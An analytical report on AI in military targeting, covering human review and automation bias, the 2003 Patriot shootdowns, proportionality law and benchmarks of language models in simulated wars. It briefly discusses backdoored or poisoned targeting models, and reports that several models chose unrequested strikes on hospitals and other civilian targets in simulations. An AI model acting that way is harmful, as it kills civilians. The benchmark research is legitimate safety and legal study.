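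The missing log matters particularly for targeting, because without one, investigators who find a wrong coordinate cannot tell who entered it, or whether it was a mistake or an attack. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs among the conditions for holding anyone accountable. Such a log can store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that a later change breaks the chain of hashes.

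The Army has since expanded the network. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the common data layer, its first major contract beyond the prototype, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans every application before admitting it and has excluded suppliers that could not meet its security requirements. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it. These measures are real improvements if they work as described, but the account comes from Army officials and does not include the number of remaining flaws.

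### No public case of a hacked model causing a strike

There appears to be no public case of a hacked or poisoned targeting model causing a strike. Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, warns that hackers could make targeting software misclassify civilian infrastructure as a military objective, but she gives no example.

The closest wartime claim to the hacking of an AI targeting system concerns an ordinary Android app that Ukrainian artillery crews used to calculate their aim. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had put malware into the app, and that it could have helped to locate the guns. Ukraine's defence ministry disputed the artillery losses CrowdStrike reported, and CrowdStrike later reduced its estimate of them. In CrowdStrike's account, the malware put the crews at risk of attack but did not change their targets.

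Enemies with access to a military network may also have better uses for it than poisoning training images, such as stealing intelligence, which is useful immediately. A poisoned image has no effect until the army trains a new model on it, deploys that model and points it at a scene containing the trigger.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. An army that discovered a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret. In March 2025 DARPA officials warned that there was no way to assess the vulnerabilities of AI systems already in military use, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). A single error triggered by a backdoor would also look much like an ordinary misclassification. To tell them apart, investigators would need the exact version of the model,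 the original image and a trustworthy log. Without that evidence, an army could miss an attack or blame hackers for its own mistake.

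## Why human review misses errors

Armed forces often answer concerns about faulty targeting software by saying that a "human in the loop" must approve each attack and can catch the software's mistakes. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September doubted whether approval is enough to keep people in control. Experiments and a well-documented case from 2003 support that doubt, though they don't show that human review is worthless.

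### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software labels a drilling truck "missile launcher" and an officer has to decide whether to approve a strike on it. To catch the error, she needs enough time to check the label. She also needs information from outside the system, such as a recent image from another aircraft, because the software has already misclassified the image on her screen. Finally, she needs the authority to refuse, which in practice means being able to hold up a strike without damaging her career.

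To catch an error, the reviewing officer has to know how the system fails. If she has heard only that the software is 90% accurate, she has no particular reason to suspect a launcher label, but if she has learned that it confuses drilling trucks with launchers, she will look for a drill mast.

### Several reviewers, one false record

Adding reviewers can greatly reduce the number of missed errors. Suppose three reviewers check 1,000 wrong targets in turn, and each misses 20% of errors independently of the others. The first approves 200 wrong targets, the second approves 40 of those, and the third approves 8, or 0.8% of the original 1,000.

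Now suppose all three reviewers check targets against the same database, and the 200 errors each one misses are those where the database is wrong. The second and third reviewers find the same false entries as the first, so all 200 wrong targets get through, and three reviews catch no more errors than one. If the database is wrong about 350 of the targets, the three reviewers miss at least 35%.

A partial overlap is almost as bad. If 150 of the 200 misses come from false entries and 50 from ordinary lapses, the second and third reviewers will catch nearly all of the 50 but none of the 150. An army that tested its reviewers one at a time would not notice the problem, because each would still miss 20%. To detect it, the army would have to count how often all three miss the same target.

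Giving a reviewer a different source of information helps far more than adding another reviewer who uses the same source. If one of the three reviewers checks a new image instead of the database and catches 80% of the false entries, the number of wrong targets approved falls from 200 to 40. If everyone who approved the strike on the school in Minab relied on the same out-of-date record, requiring another approval based on that record would have made no difference.

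Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use machines and sometimes rely on them too much. That is only part of the problem. Even if the three reviewers in the example are careful and sceptical of the software, they fail because their evidence is wrong.

Extra reviewers also block some attacks on real targets. If any one of three reviewers can stop a strike, and each independently rejects 5% of real targets by mistake, together they reject about 14%.

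### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A reviewer may not look at readily available contrary evidence, or may see it and still trust the machine. The bias can also lead people to do nothing when the software raises no alert. For example, a reviewer may not look for civilians beside a launcher if the software hasn't flagged any.

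More accurate software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software marks 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and a wary reviewer catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better version makes only 50 errors, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches half, so 25 get through.

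In the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered advice, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

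Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

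That explanation is plausible, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The fall from 25% to 16% could therefore mean that people with more AI background resisted bad advice, or that they ignored more good advice. There is some support for the idea that they resisted bad advice, because among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

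In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers trials with AI advice in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

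Both percentages understate the problem because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, even though they could have checked it against the picture.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference for the civilians. An army would want its officers to respond as the cadets did.

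It is less clear that military training explains the result. The cadets volunteered, scored higher on average in the practice rounds (77% against 52%) and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. The percentages do not carry over to war either, because no one in the experiment was tired from weeks of similar alerts or had a commander waiting for an answer, and mistakes could not kill anyone. The test also could not measure what people overlook when the software gives no alert.

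### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude it was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

The sample size casts doubt on that conclusion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds included AI advice, so there should have been roughly 520 easier trials with advice. The cadets' percentages come from 516 trials, nearly all of them. Many of these must therefore be trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted it. When correct advice matched a cadet's first answer, the cadet had no reason to change it, but the scoring apparently counts this as rejecting the advice. The 44.4% is therefore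 a poor measure of how often cadets distrusted the algorithm.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

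The harm from rejecting correct advice depends on the advice. An officer who wrongly rejects the label "launcher" loses a target, but one who wrongly rejects a warning that a building is a school may kill the children inside. It would therefore be a mistake to train reviewers simply to distrust software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, killing three people. The human role in these failures is unusually well documented.

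The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a Patriot battery wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. Their screen showed the symbol for such a missile, the aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

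FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it appeared to its crew to be working. The missing reply seemed to confirm the Patriot's classification. The Patriot battery also lacked its communications suite and was operating separately from its headquarters, which the article calls autonomous mode. The term does not mean that the missile chose its own target. The Patriot crew therefore had little outside information for checking the symbol on the screen.

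After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the Patriot system fires unless an operator stops it, but kept their launchers on standby so that it could not fire. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied the system for decades.

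On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

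In this case a person took the last step before the launch, but this safeguard failed because the officer either did not know or did not remember that his order would let the system fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

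*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that this information never reached the operators' training. The Army's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question, and training was mostly rote drills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at tracking everything else in the air.

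The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board judged missile defence itself favourably, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life.

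The inquiries recommended better equipment and training as well as human control. The Defense Science Board called for reliable identification equipment, safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and new software, displays and training that would give operators more control. It also wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Hawley's team recommended more expert crews and a clear rule that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision to fire. The identification equipment and the links matter most for catching a false symbol because they give the crew evidence from another source.

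### Does speed make review a formality?

Hehir (2026) argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that AI now produces targets faster than people can verify them. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding limits on autonomous weapons. She cites the 4,000 targets that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit in the first four days of their campaign in Iran, and the few seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the Gaza reports were probably wrong about the time spent on each target.

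The number of strikes is not enough to work out how long each review took, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have examined some of them before the war. Maven's reported pace in Iran was about 21 targets an hour. If each target needed two hours of one person's time, about 42 reviewers would have to work at once, which a large headquarters could manage.

Human review becomes a formality when an army speeds up its decisions and cuts staff at the same time. US Army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour. At that rate, spending two hours reviewing each decision would require 2,000 people, and a Maven cell of 20 would have just over a minute for each one.

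More staff can't help when the decision must be made within a minute, as it was with the Tornado. The British inquiry found that waiting would probably have helped, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had represented a real missile, waiting could have got the system's crew killed. A quick decision is much easier to justify in such cases than in a planned strike on a building.

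There is little experimental evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that, after AI advice, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

Under time pressure, people may ignore advice instead of accepting it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse an invented air-traffic system whose recommendations take too long to understand. They suggest that controllers might accept such advice blindly or stop paying attention to it, and in both cases they would not be checking it.

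Armed forces reply that people keep final authority and software handles routine work so that staff can spend more time on hard cases. Suppose ten analysts have eight hours each, or 4,800 minutes in total, to review 200 targets. Without software, each target gets 24 minutes. If software prepares the evidence so well that 160 easy cases need only five minutes each, the other 40 can have 100 minutes each. But if the commander uses the time saved to lengthen the list to 960 targets, every case gets five minutes, including the hard ones.

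The reply also depends on the software or the staff recognising hard cases. A blurred image with a confidence score of 0.5 looks hard, but an outdated database entry with exact coordinates looks easy, as does an unfamiliar object that the model labels with 95% confidence. These errors would probably end up among the cases that get five minutes of review.

The dispute would be easier to settle with records of how long reviewers spent on each target, whether they opened a separate source, and what happened when they refused. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice. But a 99% approval rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

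A better test would add known false targets to the queue in an exercise, including some based on false records, at the speed and staffing planned for war. The military's case would be much stronger if reviewers caught nearly all of them, even as the pace increased. If they caught most at ten targets an hour but few at a hundred, the critics would be right about speed. If they missed the targets based on false records even with plenty of time, slowing down would not be enough, and they would need another source of information. There appear to be no public results of such a test for Maven or Lavender.

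## Weighing military advantage against civilian harm

Before approving a strike on a missile launcher beside a block of flats, a reviewer must confirm that the launcher is real and judge whether destroying it would justify the expected civilian deaths. Software already supplies some of the figures for this second judgement, and some researchers have proposed that it make the judgement itself.

### What the rule requires

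The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks not to launch one that they expect to break this rule, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would. The commander therefore has to judge the expected civilian harm, the military advantage, and whether the harm is excessive.

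Expected harm is a forecast, so an attack's legality depends on what the commander could foresee, not on the result. An attack may be lawful even if it kills 20 people whose presence nobody could have discovered. It may also be unlawful when only luck prevented any deaths.

The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which, according to Vestner (2024) in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, requires more certainty about the benefit and a closer causal link between the attack and the benefit. Destroying a bridge that enemy tanks are about to cross clearly qualifies, but a hope that the attack will somehow shorten the war does not.

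The treaty doesn't define "excessive". Vestner reports that an expert meeting on the rule, held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2016, achieved little clarity. The ICRC has suggested an absolute limit on civilian losses, but critics reply that the treaty requires weighing harm against advantage and sets no ceiling. Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* that the usual standard is what a reasonable, trained commander would have decided in the same circumstances.

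The ICRC places this comparison after two requirements, that the weapon and the target are both lawful. Attackers must also take precautions, and CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, lists target verification, warnings and the choice of weapon among them. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how the law of war applies to cyber operations, attackers must take steps to minimise civilian harm even when that harm would not be excessive. If waiting until the residents leave for work would cut the expected deaths from 14 to three and the launcher will still be there, the commander normally has to wait.

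### What a detector leaves out

A detector might output the label "missile launcher", a pair of coordinates and a confidence score of 0.93 for the launcher. The table compares this output with what the commander has to know.

| What the commander has to judge | What the detector supplies | Where the rest could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the object is a lawful target | A label and a confidence score | Other intelligence, a recent image |
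| How many civilians are nearby | Nothing, unless a second model counts people | Drone video, phone data, population records |
| How likely the weapon is to kill them | Nothing | Weapon tests, blast models |
| What the attack would gain | Nothing | The commander's plan and the state of the battle |
| Whether a less harmful attack would do | Nothing | Staff who compare weapons, times and targets |
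| Whether the harm is excessive | Nothing | The commander's judgement |

The confidence score does not measure military importance. The same launcher, with the same score of 0.93, may matter a great deal an hour before it fires and hardly at all once its crew has run out of missiles and abandoned it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) concludes that users must weigh a system's results in light of the current situation, which usually requires some form of human control.

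### Estimating civilian harm

Armed forces have long used computers to estimate civilian harm. Vestner describes collateral damage estimation, a method that combines empirical data, past observations, probability calculations and modelling. It generally has five levels. At the lower levels, staff check whether the weapon's effects could reach any civilian building and whether a different weapon or fuze would avoid the harm. If they cannot rule out harm, they estimate the number of casualties. The commander then decides whether that number is acceptable.

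In its simplest form, the estimate is a sum over everyone who might be nearby:

expected deaths = sum of (chance that the person is there × chance that the weapon kills a person who is there)

Suppose 28 people live in the block of flats, each is at home half the time, and the planned bomb would kill everyone inside. The expected number of deaths is 14. A smaller bomb that kills half the people inside would reduce it to seven.

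An expected number is an average, so the actual toll may be much higher. If the 28 residents come and go independently, there is about a 29% chance that more than 15 are at home. Families tend to be at home together, which makes very high and very low numbers more likely.

Sources told +972 Magazine that software estimated how many people were in a house in Gaza by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house of ten counted as a house of five. The sources also said that, to save time, the Israeli army did not watch the houses to check the estimates. The army says its directives require an assessment of the expected civilian harm for each target.

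If the sources are right, the estimate could be accurate for the neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for nearly every house in it. When families leave together, half of the houses hold ten people and half hold none, so an estimate of five per house is wrong for all of them. Waiting to strike until a wanted man is at home makes the error worse, because the army is then mostly choosing houses whose families have stayed, where the right number is closer to ten.

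### Casualty cut-off values

A casualty cut-off value is a preset number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two American values from a 2014 study of leaked documents and testimony. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported value for strikes in towns was 35, above which a strike could need approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense. Dorsey classes these values as policy, so an army can change them without a change in the law.

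Suppose an army limits expected civilian deaths to 15 per strike, and staff bring an officer two proposals. The first is to bomb a broken-down enemy lorry parked under a block of flats. The staff expect 14 civilian deaths, and the enemy has hundreds of other lorries. The second is to bomb the only bridge an enemy division can use to reach a surrounded town. The division is about to cross, and the staff expect 16 civilian deaths.

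The limit determines only who has to decide on a strike. It takes no account of what the strike would gain, so it does not perform the legal weighing. The officer can approve the strike on the lorry himself because it is under the limit, although 14 deaths for a useless lorry would almost certainly be excessive. The strike on the bridge may well be lawful, but it has to go to a higher commander because it is over the limit. If the answer takes an hour, the division may already have crossed.

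A per-strike limit also doesn't cap total civilian deaths. An officer who approves 100 strikes with 14 expected deaths each has accepted 1,400 expected deaths without asking a superior. The law also assesses each attack separately, but unlike the limit, it requires a sufficient military advantage each time.

Cut-off values are still useful. Staff have to produce an estimate, and the worst cases go to people with more authority and usually a wider view of the campaign. An army can also set the limit at zero or one, which is far stricter than the law. But officers may start to treat a number below the limit as permission. Dorsey warns of this and of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who has read "14, below limit" may adjust too little when a new report suggests that more families have returned. Software makes this more likely if it calculates the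 estimate, compares it with the limit and displays the result beside hundreds of others.

### Whether software could do the weighing

Those who think software cannot weigh military advantage against civilian harm give three main reasons. Military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which may exist partly in his head. The advantage can also change within minutes, as when the division in the example turns back and the bridge loses its value. Finally, military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. Vestner quotes the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who compared them to apples and oranges, and the US Law of War Manual, which says the comparison does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis.

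Researchers have tried to measure civilian harm and military advantage in a common unit. Vestner describes a computational model by Zurek and colleagues that assigns numerical weights to both, accounts for probabilities and compares the two sides. The result of such a model depends on the weights, as a much simpler version shows. Suppose staff give an attack an advantage score of 30 out of 100 and expect 14 civilian deaths, each with a weight of 1. If a point of advantage has a weight of 0.5, the advantage comes to 15 and outweighs the deaths. If the weight is 0.4, the advantage comes to 12 and the attack is excessive. Somebody has to choose the weight, because the treaty doesn't provide one.

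It is also unclear what counts as military advantage. The model by Zurek and colleagues includes preserving the attacker's forces. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts would not count this in the situation they were discussing, and thought it mattered only for deciding which precautions are feasible.

The lack of a common unit is the weakest of the three reasons, because it is a problem for people too. Two commanders with the same facts may reach opposite decisions, and neither has to reveal how many deaths he thinks a bridge is worth. A weight written into software would at least apply the same way every time, and lawyers could inspect it. Vestner expects AI to push the law towards measurable standards of this kind. Dorsey thinks something would be lost, because the judgement is meant to be difficult when the stakes are so high. A written weight could expose a callous policy,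 but software could also apply that policy to thousands of strikes before anyone outside the army saw it.

Responsibility would stay with people in any case. Drinkall cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli's point that the law of war is addressed only to human beings. Software can neither obey nor break the proportionality rule, so the practical question is how far a commander may rely on its result.

#### Limits set in advance

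One reply to the objections is that a commander can weigh military advantage against civilian harm before launch. She might decide that destroying any enemy air-defence radar in a certain stretch of desert during the next 30 minutes is worth up to two civilian deaths. The weapon then has to recognise a radar, stay inside the area, count the people nearby and stop when the time is up, but it doesn't have to judge military advantage.

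This works well if the area is nearly empty, the period is short and every target of that type has about the same value, but badly in a city over several hours. Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled if the expected civilian harm becomes excessive relative to the military advantage, which can happen because harm rises or because advantage falls. A camera may detect a bus stopping beside the radar, but it is much less likely to reveal that the air raid the strike was meant to support has been called off. Somebody therefore has to be able to recall the weapon, which is impossible once the communications link is lost.

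#### Better forecasts of harm

Software may well estimate civilian harm better than people do. It can simulate a blast thousands of times, compare dozens of aim points and combine video with records of when a street is busy. Its most convincing use in the whole process is to search for a less harmful attack. If it finds that using a smaller bomb two hours later would reduce expected civilian deaths from 14 to 2 without losing the target, it helps the commander meet her duty of precaution, and nobody has to decide how many deaths the military advantage would justify.

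The value of software that predicts civilian deaths depends on checking its forecasts against results. An army that predicted 14 deaths has to find out how many people died, which is difficult in a collapsed building on enemy territory. If it records only the deaths it can confirm from the air, software trained on those records will underestimate the deaths from future strikes.

#### Arkin's ethical governor

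The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and earlier papers, he proposed an "ethical governor", a program between the part of a weapon that plans an attack and the part that fires. The plan goes through several checks:

1. The governor compares the attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Any match blocks it.
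2. It looks for an order or rule that requires the use of force against this target. Without one, the weapon does not fire.
3. It estimates the civilian harm from the available weapons and firing positions, and looks for a combination that would work with less harm.
4. It compares the remaining harm with the military importance of the target and blocks the attack if the harm is too great.

The governor can stop an attack but cannot start one. Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in computer simulations. In one, it stopped a drone from firing on fighters gathered in a cemetery. Arkin argued that a weapon with a governor could behave better than soldiers, because it feels no fear or anger and does not have to shoot first to protect itself, but he did not claim it would be perfect.

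The governor would handle the lorry and the bridge better than a flat limit of 15 because it takes the target's importance into account. But people have to rate that importance and decide how much harm is acceptable at each rating. In effect, the governor has several cut-off values instead of one, and how humane a graded limit is depends on the values people choose. The limits reported for Lavender's targets also rose with the target's rank.

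The first check has a similar weakness. In the simulation, the program had the cemetery on its map, but a weapon in war would have to recognise protected places and people from its own sensors and records. It would miss them wherever its sensors or records failed.

### Tests of language models

A language model can read a commander's plan and the intelligence reports, so in principle it could use information about military advantage that a detector lacks. Researchers have begun to test how such models behave when targeting law applies.

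Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in simulated air conflicts. Each simulation had six invented nations, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. In each turn, a nation could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were against military targets, five against dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five against plainly civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

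| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one sixth | 14.77 |

Only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes is statistically clear. The region had little effect. Six nations with three actions each over 14 turns could take up to 252 actions per simulation, so civilian strikes were rare even for LLaMA-3.1. But these strikes hit hospitals and homes, and nobody had asked for them.

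Drinkall also estimated the deaths expected from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, based on three historical cases for each kind of target. A bridge counted as five deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose more harmful targets as the conflict went on.

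The benchmark does not test proportionality because it has no measure of military advantage. A model that bombed a railway station to stop an invasion would get the same score as one that bombed it for no military gain. Deliberate strikes on hospitals that are not military objectives violate the principle of distinction, so they are unlawful whatever the gain. Drinkall also acknowledges that half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the models were not compared with human players. The models are much older than those available a year later.

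A model can answer questions about military law correctly and refuse openly unlawful requests, yet still choose an unlawful action when it is pursuing a goal over many turns. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the law of war. GPT-4o refused more than 98% of them. It also tied for first place, with 95.4%, on the 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics in *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Yet it chose to attack a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

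One question by Johns and colleagues concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the rule that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. The question tests recall of the rule, so a model could answer it without being able to tell whether 15 deaths would be excessive in any real case.

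*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) comes closer to the real task. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, asking for a plan of action in each. Three military law experts had broken the legal principles down into checklists, including one that compares expected advantage with expected harm. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the legal constraints 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Models small enough to run on a laptop complied between 31% and 38.5% of the time. Compressing one of them further, as a developer might do to fit it into a drone, reduced its compliance from 31% to 7.5%.

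Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, ahead of attacks on protected sites at 27%. According to Li and colleagues, the large commercial models mostly made subtle errors in weighing military advantage against civilian harm, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that they were protected. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

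These scores are less precise than they look. Three of the tested language models also graded the answers. In a check on 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts in 85% to 93% of cases, so the graders' error rate was about as large as the best model's failure rate. Li and colleagues also date their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March. The large gap between big and small models probably reflects a real difference, but the order of the top three may not.

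Simulations can reveal that a failure is possible, so an army can look for it before deployment. Researchers can also use them to compare models under identical conditions and learn what makes the models perform worse, such as a long conflict or compression. However, simulations cannot provide an error rate for war, where the orders, data and pressures differ, and they reveal little about military models that outsiders cannot test.

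Proportionality judgments are also hard to test because there is often no agreed right answer to score against. Testers could partly get round this by comparing pairs of cases. In one pair, they could keep expected civilian deaths at 14 and change only the military advantage, from destroying a useless lorry to destroying a vital bridge. In another, they could keep the advantage fixed and change the number of deaths. A model that gives the same answer every time is not weighing advantage against harm, and one that becomes more likely to recommend an attack as deaths rise is defective. If commanders judged the same cases, testers could also check whether the model's answers differ from the commanders' answers more than those differ from one another.

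### When the record is wrong

Li and colleagues also tested models on incomplete and conflicting information. When 40% of the tactical information in a scenario was missing, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When conflicting reports replaced the same share, it fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict, which is worrying for targeting. A careful reader can at least notice when reports conflict, but a single wrong record may not conflict with anything in the file.

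Suppose an army left its barracks years ago and the building is now a school with 150 pupils, but a database still lists it as a barracks with 60 soldiers. Staff expect a strike to kill two civilians in the street. On those figures, almost any commander, governor or language model would approve the strike. But the expected harm leaves out the pupils, and the expected advantage depends on killing 60 soldiers who are not there. The school is not a lawful target, so the comparison should never have taken place.

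When software wrongly marks a man as a fighter, his death counts as military advantage instead of civilian harm. If an army bombs a house and kills one fighter and one wrongly marked civilian, its records will show two fighters killed and no civilian deaths. Such errors also make the casualty estimates look more accurate than they are.

A collateral damage estimate like the one for the barracks assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If there is a 20% chance that the building is a school, and the strike would kill all 150 people inside, the expected number of civilian deaths rises from 2 to 2 + 0.2 × 150 = 32. This is more than twice a limit of 15, which the original estimate fell well below.

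Vestner suggests that armies could define the absence of doubt as a fixed level of certainty, for example 80%. Here, that threshold would allow the strike despite a one-in-five chance of killing 150 children. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", because it neither matches how armies target nor captures the balance the law requires. The example supports their view, since a mistake about an isolated radar would do far less harm than a mistake about this building.

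If there is doubt whether a school or other normally civilian building is being used to support the enemy's military action, Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is not. But the presumption applies only when there is doubt, and an officer who reads "barracks" in a database has no reason to suspect that the building is a school. The duty to verify the target therefore matters more here than weighing advantage against harm. In this example, better weighing software would only have approved the strike sooner, but a recent picture of the playground would have shown that the building was a school and saved the pupils.

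## When a targeting failure is an indiscriminate attack

Civilian deaths alone do not make an attack indiscriminate, and neither does an error in the software that chose the target. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack:

- An attack that nobody has directed at a specific military objective. Artillery crews who shell a town without knowing what is at the coordinates commit one, and so would an officer who let software fire at every mobile phone in a district.
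- An attack with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. The usual example is the German V-2 rocket of 1944, which could hit London but not a chosen barracks in London.
- An attack with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A contagious disease is the classic case, and a computer worm that spreads from a military network to hospitals could be another.

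In each case, the attack must also be of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians "without distinction". Article 51(5) adds two more examples: disproportionate attacks and the bombardment of a whole town because it contains several separate military objectives.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Human Rights Watch (2026) applies the ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) writes that the United States accepts that the duty to take precautions is customary law.

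### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate use

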